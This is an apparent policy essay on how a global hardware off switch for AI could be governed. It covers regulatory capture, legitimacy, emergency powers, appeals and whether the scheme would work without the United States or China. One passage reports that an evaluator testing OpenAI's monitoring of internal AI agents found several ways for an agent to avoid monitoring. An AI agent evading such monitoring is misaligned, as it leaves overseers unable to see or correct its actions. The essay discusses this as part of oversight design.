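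The industry's intent is plain, but its effect is harder to measure. The WHO's members adopted a tobacco control treaty in 2003 despite the campaign, and its Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. That didn't end the problem. *Author Cites Persistent Tobacco Industry Attempts To Influence WHO* (Ngo, 2013) reports that Zeltner was still warning of industry manipulation ten years later. A key holder could not keep AI companies at the same distance, because nobody can examine an unreleased model unless its developer provides access, whereas doctors can study smoking without help from cigarette makers.

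Governments have openly put shipping companies on their delegations to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates ships. InfluenceMap, a British research group, found that 31% of the countries at a 2017 meeting of the IMO's environment committee had business representatives on their delegations. A private company in Virginia runs the ship registry of the Marshall Islands, one of the largest in the world, and has often represented the country at the IMO.

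Their presence doesn't prove capture, since a shipping regulator needs people who understand the industry. The IMO has also tightened its climate targets, from halving emissions by 2050 to reaching net zero around then. But the same practice would be dangerous on the board of a key holder, because a small state could name an AI company's employees as its delegates unless the rules forbade it. The company would then have a vote on whether to stop its own machines.

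### Threats against officials

In 2002 the United States forced out José Bustani, the Brazilian head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Member states had re-elected him unanimously two years earlier. Bustani was trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, and he believes Washington feared that inspections there would weaken its case for war. American officials accused him of mismanagement. After a no-confidence motion against him failed in the organisation's council in March, they called a special conference of all members. On 22 April, 48 states voted to dismiss him, 7 voted against and 43 abstained. In July 2003 an international labour tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but by then a successor had held the post for about a year.

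A director who withheld a signature would face the same danger. Governments could replace the director within a few months, and the successor could start signing long before a two-year pause ended. The rules should allow dismissal only for proven misconduct and require a court to confirm the dismissal before it takes effect.

Sanctions put pressure on officials whom a government can't dismiss. The United States began sanctioning staff of the International Criminal Court in February 2025, and by the end of the year it had sanctioned eleven judges and prosecutors. The court had investigated American forces and issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost access to his Microsoft email and his bank accounts. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court itself. Nicolas Guillou,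 a French judge, told *Le Monde* that American companies such as Amazon and PayPal had closed his accounts and that some banks outside the United States also turned away people under sanctions. The court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. It had not withdrawn the warrant for Israel's prime minister by the end of 2025. Russia had earlier put several of the court's officials on a wanted list over the court's warrant for Vladimir Putin.

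Sanctions would affect a key holder differently, because the hardware stops when signatures don't arrive. A government that froze the holder's accounts and software could cause the halt it wanted to prevent. To keep the machines running, it would need cooperation from the holder's officials, a more obedient successor or a stolen key. If a government wanted a halt, however, it could cause one by cutting the holder off from its suppliers. The holder would therefore need banks and software suppliers that no single government could order to drop it. Its officials would still be personally vulnerable, and one who expected to lose their own bank account might sign to avoid that.

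Governments can threaten a board's members as well as its staff. In October 2025 the International Maritime Organization was considering a plan to charge ships for their emissions. American officials warned countries supporting it that they could face port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions on individual officials. A week later the members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year, even though the main shipowners' association had backed the plan.

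### OpenAI's dismissals and the charge against Amodei

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 concerned one of the few ways outsiders learn about unreleased models. On 9 October the company announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press. Korbak said he was told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

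Nobody outside can settle this without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and a company can enforce a reasonable rule in a way that frightens people with something important to report. The episode didn't end METR's work on the company. OpenAI had voluntarily let METR spend three weeks testing the system used to watch the company's internal AI agents, and METR published the results on 22 October. The testers had found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

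For a key holder, the effect on other employees matters more than the company's motive. If employees believe that talking to an evaluator could get them fired, the holder will hear less, whether or not the belief is correct. The treaty behind the switch could list evaluators to whom any employee may report a danger, whatever the company's policy. In return, those evaluators would have to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety.

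Proposals to regulate AI have also drawn accusations of capture. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported that David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

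A serious argument supports the charge. Large companies can afford assessments that might ruin a small rival, and a compulsory wait could preserve the lead of whoever is ahead. Carpenter and Moss discuss a similar claim about American textile firms, which stopped opposing limits on cotton dust once they had met them. The economist Kip Viscusi suspected the firms valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support could explain equally well why they stopped objecting.

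Sacks's charge falls well short of their standard. No regulator exists yet for Anthropic to capture, so the claim is a prediction, as Olney's was. The plan would also restrict Anthropic's most valuable work. The details of a law would be better evidence: whether it spared small developers, who appointed and paid the evaluators, and whether it exempted models the leading companies had already built. Opponents would make the same accusation against any switch AI companies helped design, so its founders should be ready to answer those questions.

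### How well the defences work

In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter call weak evidence an "open secret" in research on capture. Particular remedies also have a patchy record.

Assured funding would have removed the worry that led the World Bank to act improperly in 2017. A key holder that needed $200 million a year could draw 4% annually from a $5 billion endowment. But the IMF covers its running costs mainly from its lending, and the United States still influences it through the largest share of votes and its influence over the managers. An endowment would therefore help only if no single government controlled appointments. It should also not be held entirely in dollars, because the United States could freeze them.

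Cooling-off periods bar officials from industry jobs for a year or two after they leave, but the problem they address is worse at some agencies than at others. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Yet a study of lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, led by Ed deHaan, found that those who later joined firms defending companies had mostly been tougher in office, perhaps to show off their skill. In AI, two years away from the leading companies would leave an engineer badly out of date, so few would accept the ban without pay. If 20 people left each year and were each paid $1 million a year for two years, the cost would be $40 million a year, a fifth of that $200 million budget.

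Rotating members through short terms, with a ban on immediate re-election, didn't prevent the trade in votes at the Security Council. With a fixed rota, buyers know well in advance whom to pay. Drawing panel members by lot shortly before they meet would leave less time to reach them. They would still have to disclose their income, because even temporary appointees can be paid secretly, as tobacco companies did with an adviser to a WHO committee.

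Publishing reasons would have helped at the World Bank. Machen and colleagues recommended written methods, outside audits and access to the data for independent researchers, all of which make quiet changes harder. Publishing each person's vote is riskier. The rewards that Dreher, Lang and colleagues measured went to countries whose votes were public, and the United States could single out judges because it knew who had signed which decision. The European Central Bank explains its interest rate decisions but does not publish how each governor voted, partly to protect them from pressure at home. A key holder's committee could publish its reasoning and the range of its members' estimates without attaching names.

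Rival technical staffs can catch what insiders miss, as METR's test of OpenAI's monitoring did, but they can also be wrong in a way that suits whoever chose them. In 1976 the CIA let outside experts known as Team B reassess Soviet military strength. Several had been picked for their hawkish views, and the team greatly overestimated Soviet strength. Three key holders could each choose a team and have it record its estimate before seeing the others'. Teams assessing AI would also have frequent chances to forecast smaller questions, such as whether the next model will pass a given test, and the holders could give more weight to the teams that had forecast best.

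## What would make the authority to halt AI legitimate?

Even a key holder that nobody had captured would need the right to stop other people's machines. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing violations. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has this right.

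The chips would stop whether or not anyone accepted the key holder's authority, but governments would first have to make those chips compulsory, and later admit inspectors and not tamper with the locks during a halt. They are more likely to do this if they think the key holder is entitled to order a halt. Buchanan and Keohane set a lower standard of legitimacy for international institutions than philosophers usually set for states, partly because such institutions seldom use coercion. A key holder could stop machines against their owners' will, so it arguably has to meet a higher standard than the one Buchanan and Keohane propose.

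### Consent, votes and results

On the simplest view, an international body is legitimate if states created it by treaty, but their consent has to cover the power in question. The IAEA's members agreed to nuclear inspections and the ITU's members agreed to common rules for telecommunications, but neither group agreed to let an official stop its data centres.

Buchanan and Keohane don't think state consent is enough to make a global institution legitimate. Governments that abuse their own citizens have no legitimate authority to pass on, and weak states often join a body such as the World Trade Organization because staying out would harm them too much. Requiring every state to agree would also give tyrannies a veto. Buchanan and Keohane would presume an institution illegitimate unless democracies that respect rights continue to consent to it. China's agreement matters more in practice than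 almost any other country's, but by this reasoning it would add little or no legitimacy because China is a one-party state.

A democratic standard would give a say to everyone the decision affects, which for a global halt means nearly everyone alive. Buchanan and Keohane consider this unattainable for now, because there is no worldwide political community that debates common problems and many countries lack a free press.

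Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, points out that under the philosopher Thomas Christiano's theory, giving equal votes to people with unequal stakes would produce illegitimate law. The owner of a data centre has far more money at stake in a halt than a farmer in Bihar, but both could die in a catastrophe. Equal votes are therefore easier to defend for a halt than for a trade dispute.

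In other theories, an authority's legitimacy depends on its results. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguishes "input" legitimacy, which comes from participation, from "output" legitimacy, which a government earns by solving its people's common problems. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz holds that an authority is legitimate over people if following it helps them act on the reasons they already have better than relying on their own judgement would. This might apply to AI companies. Each might want to stop but keep going because its rivals would, and a common halt would let all of them do what they already had reason to do.

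*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that Raz's test of legitimate authority requires people to be able to assess an authority's record, though not to understand its reasoning. Whoever held a switch in reserve would have hardly any record to assess. After 500 weeks of signing, people would know only that no catastrophe had occurred, and after a halt they couldn't observe whether it had prevented a disaster. Even a good record of forecasting smaller events wouldn't prove good judgement about a catastrophe.

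Rost also describes what the philosopher David Estlund calls the "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that superior knowledge gives someone the right to command. A doctor may know best and still have no right to operate on a patient who refuses. The comparison is weaker for AI, because a company running a dangerous AI system is more like a patient with an infectious disease.

### Buchanan and Keohane's test

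Buchanan and Keohane's own standard combines several of these ideas. An institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states and meet three criteria.

*Minimal moral acceptability* means that the holder of the switch must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as the rights to physical security and subsistence. A holder could fail this criterion by repeatedly cutting off hospitals from systems they relied on without a plan to protect patients.

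*Comparative benefit* means that the authority must provide something valuable that no feasible alternative would provide much better. A global switch would fail this test if national regulators could stop dangerous systems equally well and with fewer drawbacks.

*Institutional integrity* requires an institution's conduct to roughly match its stated goals and procedures. Buchanan and Keohane's example of a failure is the UN's Oil-for-Food Program, which let Iraq sell $64.2 billion of oil under sanctions to pay for food. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks. A key holder would lack integrity if it claimed to assess the danger every week but signed without doing so.

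Outsiders often can't check these things, so Buchanan and Keohane also want institutions to justify controversial decisions publicly and release the information that critics need. If an institution refuses, people may reasonably suspect the worst, as a buyer would if the seller of a used car wouldn't let a mechanic examine it. A key holder would have good reasons to keep some evidence secret, such as how a model had evaded its developer's controls. It could publish its reasoning at once and the technical details after engineers had fixed the weakness.

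Accountability helps only if the institution answers to the right people. Buchanan and Keohane write that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors.

### Credible neutrality

Five years before he proposed the switch, Buterin suggested a standard for judging systems that make high-stakes decisions. In Buterin (2020), *Credible Neutrality As A Guiding Principle*, a system is credibly neutral if anyone can easily see from its design that it doesn't favour or target particular people. Its rules should not name specific people or outcomes, the public should be able to verify how it works, it should be simple, and its designers should rarely change it.

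The universal signature fits this description well, since the same signature keeps everyone's machines running, but the decision to withhold it does not. Buterin contrasts a neutral rule that hides any post that five people flag with a non-neutral rule that hides posts that moderators judge to be prejudiced. A key holder deciding whether AI has become too dangerous would exercise judgement much as those moderators do.

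Buterin argues that a system has to work as well as be neutral, and that people may have to adopt an imperfectly neutral one until they find something better. In that case, he recommends safeguards such as time limits and freedom to leave. Owners of locked chips could not leave, so the other safeguards would matter more.

### Two designs compared

Suppose a new treaty gives the UN Secretary-General, the IAEA and the ITU one key each under the unanimity rule. Or suppose the council of the United States and China in MIRI's draft controls the switch, and both countries must agree before it halts anything.

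| Standard | Three UN bodies | Council of the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of states | Broad, if most states ratify the treaty | Two states decide, and others may join under pressure |
| Say for those affected | Weak and indirect | None for people in other countries |
| Results | Can act against either superpower, but with little AI expertise | Strong enforcement, but neither member can be overruled |
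| Buchanan and Keohane's test | Stronger on consent, weaker on proven benefit | Could offer the greater benefit if nothing broader is feasible |
| Credible neutrality | Gives no state a special vote | Names two privileged states |

The council would get the best results if the United States and China feared the same danger. Together they have most of the hardware, excellent intelligence services and great influence over other governments. Scher and colleagues expect other countries to join once they understand the risks, and suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure, then imposing economic sanctions if that isn't enough. But a country that signs to avoid sanctions has hardly given free consent. Nearly four-fifths of humanity lives outside the United States and China, and Chinese citizens can't vote their own government out.

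The UN bodies would start with much wider consent, but that consent would mean less if they acted quickly. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but did not report it to the Security Council until September 2026. After an earlier finding, in September 2005, the Board took more than four months to do so. To respond to an alarm within a week, each body would have to leave the decision to an official. Buchanan and Keohane warn that popular control can become nominal as the chain of delegation gets longer. A Brazilian voter, for instance, helps elect a government whose delegation casts one of more than 190 votes for the head of the ITU.

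Whether the council passes the comparative benefit test depends on what else governments would accept. If Washington and Beijing would never submit to UN officials, the council might be the best arrangement available, and its narrow membership would weaken its claim to legitimacy but not defeat it. If a broader body later became feasible, the council would have much less right to continue. Its founders could strengthen their case by promising in the treaty to admit other countries by a certain date.

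The standards also conflict on how often the rules should change. Buchanan and Keohane want outsiders to be able to challenge an institution's goals and force revisions. Buterin warns that each revision gives insiders a chance to help their friends, because by then they know who would benefit. A reasonable compromise would keep the voting rules unchanged for many years but let experts revise the technical triggers. Revisions that loosen the triggers would take effect only after a year, by which time companies' positions might have changed enough that nobody could be sure whom the revision would help.

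### Can an emergency replace consent?

Defenders of the switch could argue that consent matters less in an emergency. The argument has four premises:

1. An AI system could kill or permanently disempower people everywhere, including those who had no part in building it.
2. A halt would remove enough of the danger to justify its cost.
3. Nobody could get everyone's agreement in time, and no milder measure would work.
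4. It is permissible to impose a limited restriction on people without their consent if that is the only way to prevent a far greater harm to others.

If all four hold, a key holder may halt the hardware without the consent of everyone affected.

Many experts accept that the danger is possible. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. This supports worry about the long run, but it doesn't show that there is an emergency in any particular week. That would take evidence about a specific system, which would also have to show that the benefits of a halt would outweigh the harms.

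The law has long accepted something like the premise about permissible restrictions. In December 1849 John Geary, the mayor of San Francisco, had a house blown up to stop a fire. The owner sued for goods he could have saved, and in 1853 California's highest court refused him compensation because the destruction had been necessary. But the ruling didn't give Geary general power over the owner's property. Necessity can excuse one act without giving anyone permanent authority, and the off switch would be a permanent arrangement.

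The weakest premise is that there would be no time to seek consent. The holder of the switch may have only days to respond to an alarm, but its founders would have years to seek consent while engineers developed the chips. They couldn't justify failing to ask by pointing to the urgency of a future crisis.

Some governments would refuse consent even if the founders asked for it. A defender of the authority could reply that companies building superintelligence don't have everyone's consent either, so leaving the machines running would also impose something on people who never agreed to it. Rost mentions researchers who argue that developing superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent is an impermissible imposition. Scher and colleagues write that on the present path, one to ten people might control a superintelligence.

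This reply works well against a government that refuses because it wants to continue a dangerous project. Buchanan and Keohane similarly argue that a body created to restrain unjust wars would hardly lose its legitimacy because a democracy waging one objected. The reply works less well against a country that has no such project and would lose services it needs.

A harder objection is that the holder would decide for itself whether there was an emergency. If it only had to believe that the four premises were true, it could claim the power whenever it liked. Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency powers tend to become normal and expand. A holder that wanted to please AI companies could commit the opposite abuse and keep deciding that there was no emergency.

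One answer is to have one body make the decision and another review it. Canada did this when its government invoked the Emergencies Act against protesters in February 2022. The law required a public inquiry, and a year later the judge who led it reluctantly concluded that the government had met the legal threshold. In January 2024 a federal court judge reached the opposite conclusion. Independent reviewers can find against a government, but here they disagreed with each other and reached their conclusions long after the nine-day emergency had ended.

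Review therefore can't make the first decision safe, but it can limit how long one body's judgement prevails. This is enough to defend a short halt as necessary, provided the evidence is strong and the holder submits it to reviewers immediately. A two-year halt would leave time to consult others, so it would need their agreement. Buchanan and Keohane's exception for "extraordinary circumstances" supports a similar limit. An institution that failed one or two of their criteria might still be legitimate if the alternative were grim and there were no better option, but it would also need the means and the will to correct the failure.

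### Countries with few data centres

The partial halt proposed in *d/acc* would spare small countries' own machines but not the services they buy from abroad. A clinic in Malawi that used a model running in a Virginia data centre would lose access during a halt, even if no hardware in Malawi were fitted with the off switch.

These countries would have little influence over a halt if votes depended on owning hardware. Existing bodies give them little reason for optimism. Guey and colleagues also score the bodies and agreements they compare on how much each emphasises closing the global development divide. Six of the eight Western-led ones score zero. China's WAICO scores highest, which helps explain its appeal.

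Lefkowitz notes that under a system of voluntary agreements, states have some moral discretion over whether to join. A country can therefore stay out of a treaty it dislikes, but if it stayed out of a treaty creating the off switch, it could still lose the foreign AI services it relies on when the switch was used.

*Global Justice in a Globalizing World* offers a stronger basis for these countries' claims. It argues that a coercive global system must ensure that everyone can obtain basic necessities, including food, water and health care. If the switch is part of such a system, the switch's founders owe something to people who would lose essential services when it is used, even if their governments never signed.

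A universal signature can't spare the data centres that serve hospitals, but the founders could reserve some of the remaining 1–10% of compute for essential services in every country. Otherwise, rich customers would probably outbid poor ones for that compute. The founders could also pay for clinics to keep smaller models on ordinary computers, which a halt wouldn't affect. Countries with few data centres could make their consent conditional on these measures and on seats on the body that reviews halts.

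### Appeal and compensation

The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft describes a fifteen-seat agency with a procedure for disputes between states. Under the draft's *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, the agency's Council can recommend remedies and refer them to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. This procedure would do little for a clinic or company harmed by a halt.

The Security Council's own sanctions offer a better precedent. The Council used to freeze the assets of suspected supporters of al-Qaeda without giving them any real chance to object. In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled the EU's measures against one of them, the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi, because they violated his rights. The next year the Council created an ombudsperson's office to review such cases. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60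 days unless the sanctions committee unanimously decides to keep the name or a member refers the case to the Council.

If a review panel found a halt unjustified, the hardware could restart after a set period unless all the key holders wanted the halt to continue. A holder might refuse to obey, so the panel would need control of a spare key. But anyone who captured the panel could then restart dangerous hardware. The panel should therefore be unable to end a halt in the first two weeks, and it should have to see the holder's evidence before ruling.

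People should also be able to appeal a decision to keep signing. Companies that lose money in a halt will have lawyers to challenge it, but people endangered by a failure to halt may never learn that they had a case. The panel could accept complaints from evaluators, governments and AI company employees, and require a holder to explain why it signed despite an alarm.

Compensating people for their losses would make even a justified halt fairer. In a 1910 Minnesota case, a steamship's crew had kept it tied to a dock during a storm. The court thought the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay for the damage to the dock. Similarly, those who benefit from a halt could owe compensation to those it harms. If compensation went only to victims of mistaken halts, whoever held the switch would also have a reason never to admit a mistake.

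Nobody could afford to fully compensate everyone harmed by a halt. The UN Compensation Commission awarded about $52 billion to around 1.5 million claimants for losses from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and Iraq finished paying in 2022. If a two-year halt cost $5 trillion, as estimated earlier, $52 billion would cover about one week. A fund should pay first for lost medical care and basic services in poor countries. Investors in data centres could price in the risk beforehand, and the company whose system caused the alarm should get nothing.

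### What people say they want

On 22 October 2025, a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, organised the statement, which Rost says has over 133,000 signatories. The statement would allow development only once most scientists agree that it can go ahead safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026).

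The statement doesn't specify which public has to agree or how to measure its agreement. It also calls for public support before lifting the ban, but not before imposing it. Omitting that requirement is easier to justify for a ban on something nobody has built than for a halt to services people already rely on.

Americans are worried about AI. In a poll that the institute released with its statement, 64% said that superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in September 2026, 64% said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with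 China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

They agree much less about who should be in charge. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28% chose the industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The following month, 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*.

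None of these questions was about whether an international body should be able to switch off American data centres, and only Americans answered them. People who distrust national politicians might find an outside body more attractive, or they might trust a UN official even less. A useful survey would name the body, describe what people would lose in a halt, and put the same question to people in several countries, including some with few data centres.

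Even overwhelming support wouldn't prove that a body had the right to halt AI, since the public could be misinformed. But a body that has the right may be unable to use it without support. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023 with little explanation. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to take him back. Buterin, quoted by Fortune (2023), said the board's structure was a well-intentioned attempt to check dangerous decisions but had worked badly in practice.

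## Would it work without the United States or China?

Even a key holder with an undisputed right to halt AI could stop only the machines that contain the lock. If countries with a share s of the world's AI compute stay out of the scheme, and a halt stops a fraction k of the compute everywhere else, the halt cuts the world's AI compute by at most (1 − s) × k. Buterin wants a cut of at least 90%, so the countries that stay out can't have more than 10% of the compute between them. If they had exactly 10%, the halt would have to stop every machine everywhere else.

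*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset and China about 15% as of March 2025. The dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's total, so the true shares could be quite different. The table uses these figures and assumes that all other countries join and that a halt stops 95% of the compute in every member country.

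| Who joins | Share outside | Largest cut | Left running in the United States | Left running in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0% | 95% | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| Only the United States | 15% | 81% | 3.75 | 15 |
| Only China | 75% | 24% | 75 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 90% | 9.5% | 75 | 15 |

*The last two columns assume that the world had 100 units of compute before the halt.*

No scheme can cut the world's compute by close to 90% without the United States. China's refusal would reduce the cut by less. American companies have been building data centres very quickly, so China's share of the world's compute may have fallen since 2025. If it is now 5%, a halt without China would still cut the total by just over 90%.

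The American government would care more about who was ahead afterwards. American data centres start with five times as much compute as Chinese ones, but if the United States halted and China didn't, China would have four times as much as the United States. If China also kept building and doubled its compute every year, its 15 units would become 60 by the end of a two-year halt, and the cut in the world's compute would shrink from 81% to about 36%.

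### Who could withhold the chips

A country that stayed out would still need hardware, and other countries could refuse to sell it any without the lock. An embargo would need ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan, the American chip designers, Japan's leading toolmakers and South Korea's suppliers of the fast memory that AI chips use. The United States can't control all of this alone. According to Just Security, the first Trump administration worked with the Netherlands and Japan when it began restricting sales of chip-making equipment to China.

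China is already under a partial embargo of this kind. According to Tech Policy Press, export controls have kept the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, out of China since 2019. In spring 2026, suppliers could still legally sell older machines to most Chinese factories. Dutch sales of advanced lithography equipment to China doubled from 2022 to 2023 and doubled again in 2024. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would replace restrictions on particular companies with a countrywide ban, but China would keep the machines it has already bought.

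Huawei's AI chips come from Chinese factories that use this older equipment. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of them that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. An embargo could therefore slow the growth of China's AI compute a great deal, but it could not switch off the chips China already had. Huawei would also have no reason to fit its chips with a lock that Beijing hadn't accepted.

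American policy may even reduce the number of Chinese projects that a switch could reach. Chinese companies rent compute abroad, and a halt would stop those machines if their host countries had joined. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of compute to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Wang (2026) reported in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* that the rule gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. If the rule works, Chinese companies will have less compute overall, but a larger share of it will be in China.

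### What a pause by one country would buy

Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months. This makes sense if the closest foreign developers are about six months behind, keep working at the same speed, and would build something just as dangerous. On those assumptions, a two-year pause would gain no more time than a six-month one, because after six months the others would reach the point where the Americans had stopped.

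The speed of Chinese developers is the most doubtful assumption. They learn a lot from American models, so they might slow down once there was nobody ahead of them to imitate. They might also speed up by hiring researchers who lost their jobs in the pause. At half their earlier speed, they would take a year to close a six-month gap. For the pause to gain the full two years that Buterin wants, the embargo and the loss of American models would have to slow them to a quarter of their earlier speed.

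One critic told Buterin that no such pause would hold without military enforcement. Buterin replied that governments would build the commitment into hardware before the crisis, so a halt wouldn't need soldiers.

This is a good answer for a government that installs the chips and later changes its mind, because it would have to break the locks, which would take time and might alert inspectors. But it doesn't cover a government that never installs the chips, which somebody would still have to persuade or force to join. MIRI's draft allows military strikes as a last resort. A strike on the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons, could cause a catastrophe of its own.

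### What the two governments said in late 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing on AI (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). By the time Xi visited Washington in September, officials had held a dialogue on AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

On the day of the September talks, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), doesn't support his claim about China. In it, Xi proposes that the two countries continue their dialogue, jointly prevent misuse of AI and keep it under human control.

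The meeting produced plans for a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. The AI channel would help a key holder if either government passed on what it learned, but it doesn't oblige anyone to stop a machine.

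In Shenzhen on 19 November, where he and Xi met again, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, Associated Press, 2026). The Indian news agency IANS, working from White House pool reports, instead wrote that he opposed "any form of robust regulation" (*Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). Trump could still make a deal with China if he opposes only "globalist" rules, but he would probably reject a binding one if he opposes all robust regulation.

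Trump sounded more willing in interviews. He told NBC that he and Xi thought there should be at least minimum guardrails, but that they hadn't defined "minimum" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). He told Fox News that both leaders supported safety regulation and would work on reasonable rules, according to a Reuters report relayed in News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records only that Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI risks, and again for keeping AI under human control.

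Xi has been more consistent than Trump, but "human control" could simply mean control by the Chinese government. Neither leader has offered to let an outside body stop his country's machines, and their separate understanding on military AI concerns human involvement in decisions. They were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

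### China, Nvidia and the H20 chip

China's response to Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025 suggests how it might react to hardware that outsiders can switch off. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker AI chip, to comply with American export limits. The American government blocked its sale to China in April and reversed the decision in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the chip. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. It published no evidence of a back door in the H20.

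Nvidia denied the allegation. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a kill switch built into a chip would be a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and that it would destroy trust in American technology. He accepted features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the user chooses and controls them. Reber's objection applies to a global off switch, which is meant to work when the owner doesn't want it to.

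The regulator's suspicion led it to tell Chinese companies again, by late September, not to buy Nvidia's chips, according to the introduction to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. The United States lifted its ban on a stronger chip, the H200, in January 2026. Months later, the US commerce secretary testified that no sales had gone through and that Chinese policy was an obstacle, according to The Washington Times. Stan found that licensed chips still weren't selling in September. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so a security scare suited it, but it was still willing to go without better hardware for a long time.

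Buterin's universal signature addresses one of Beijing's fears, since Washington couldn't use it to stop only Chinese machines. But Chinese engineers would still have to make sure that a chip designed in California contained the agreed lock and no second, secret one. American engineers would have the same worry about Chinese chips. It would help if each country made its own chips, using a lock whose design was public, and let the other take samples apart. Each would then run hardware it had built itself, although a flaw in the shared design could still affect everybody, as Reber feared.

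### Threats, brakes and inspectors

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China won't accept an agreement to slow AI if it leaves China permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal. Chips, chip-making tools and rented compute are the obvious things to throttle.

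Their premise is a serious problem for a universal signature. If a halt stopped 95% of the compute in each country, the United States would still have five times as much as China, so the halt would freeze the ranking. China might accept this for a year or two if it feared the danger, but not if it thought it was about to catch up. Washington could offer to ease its export controls in return, which would shrink its lead but still leave it ahead.

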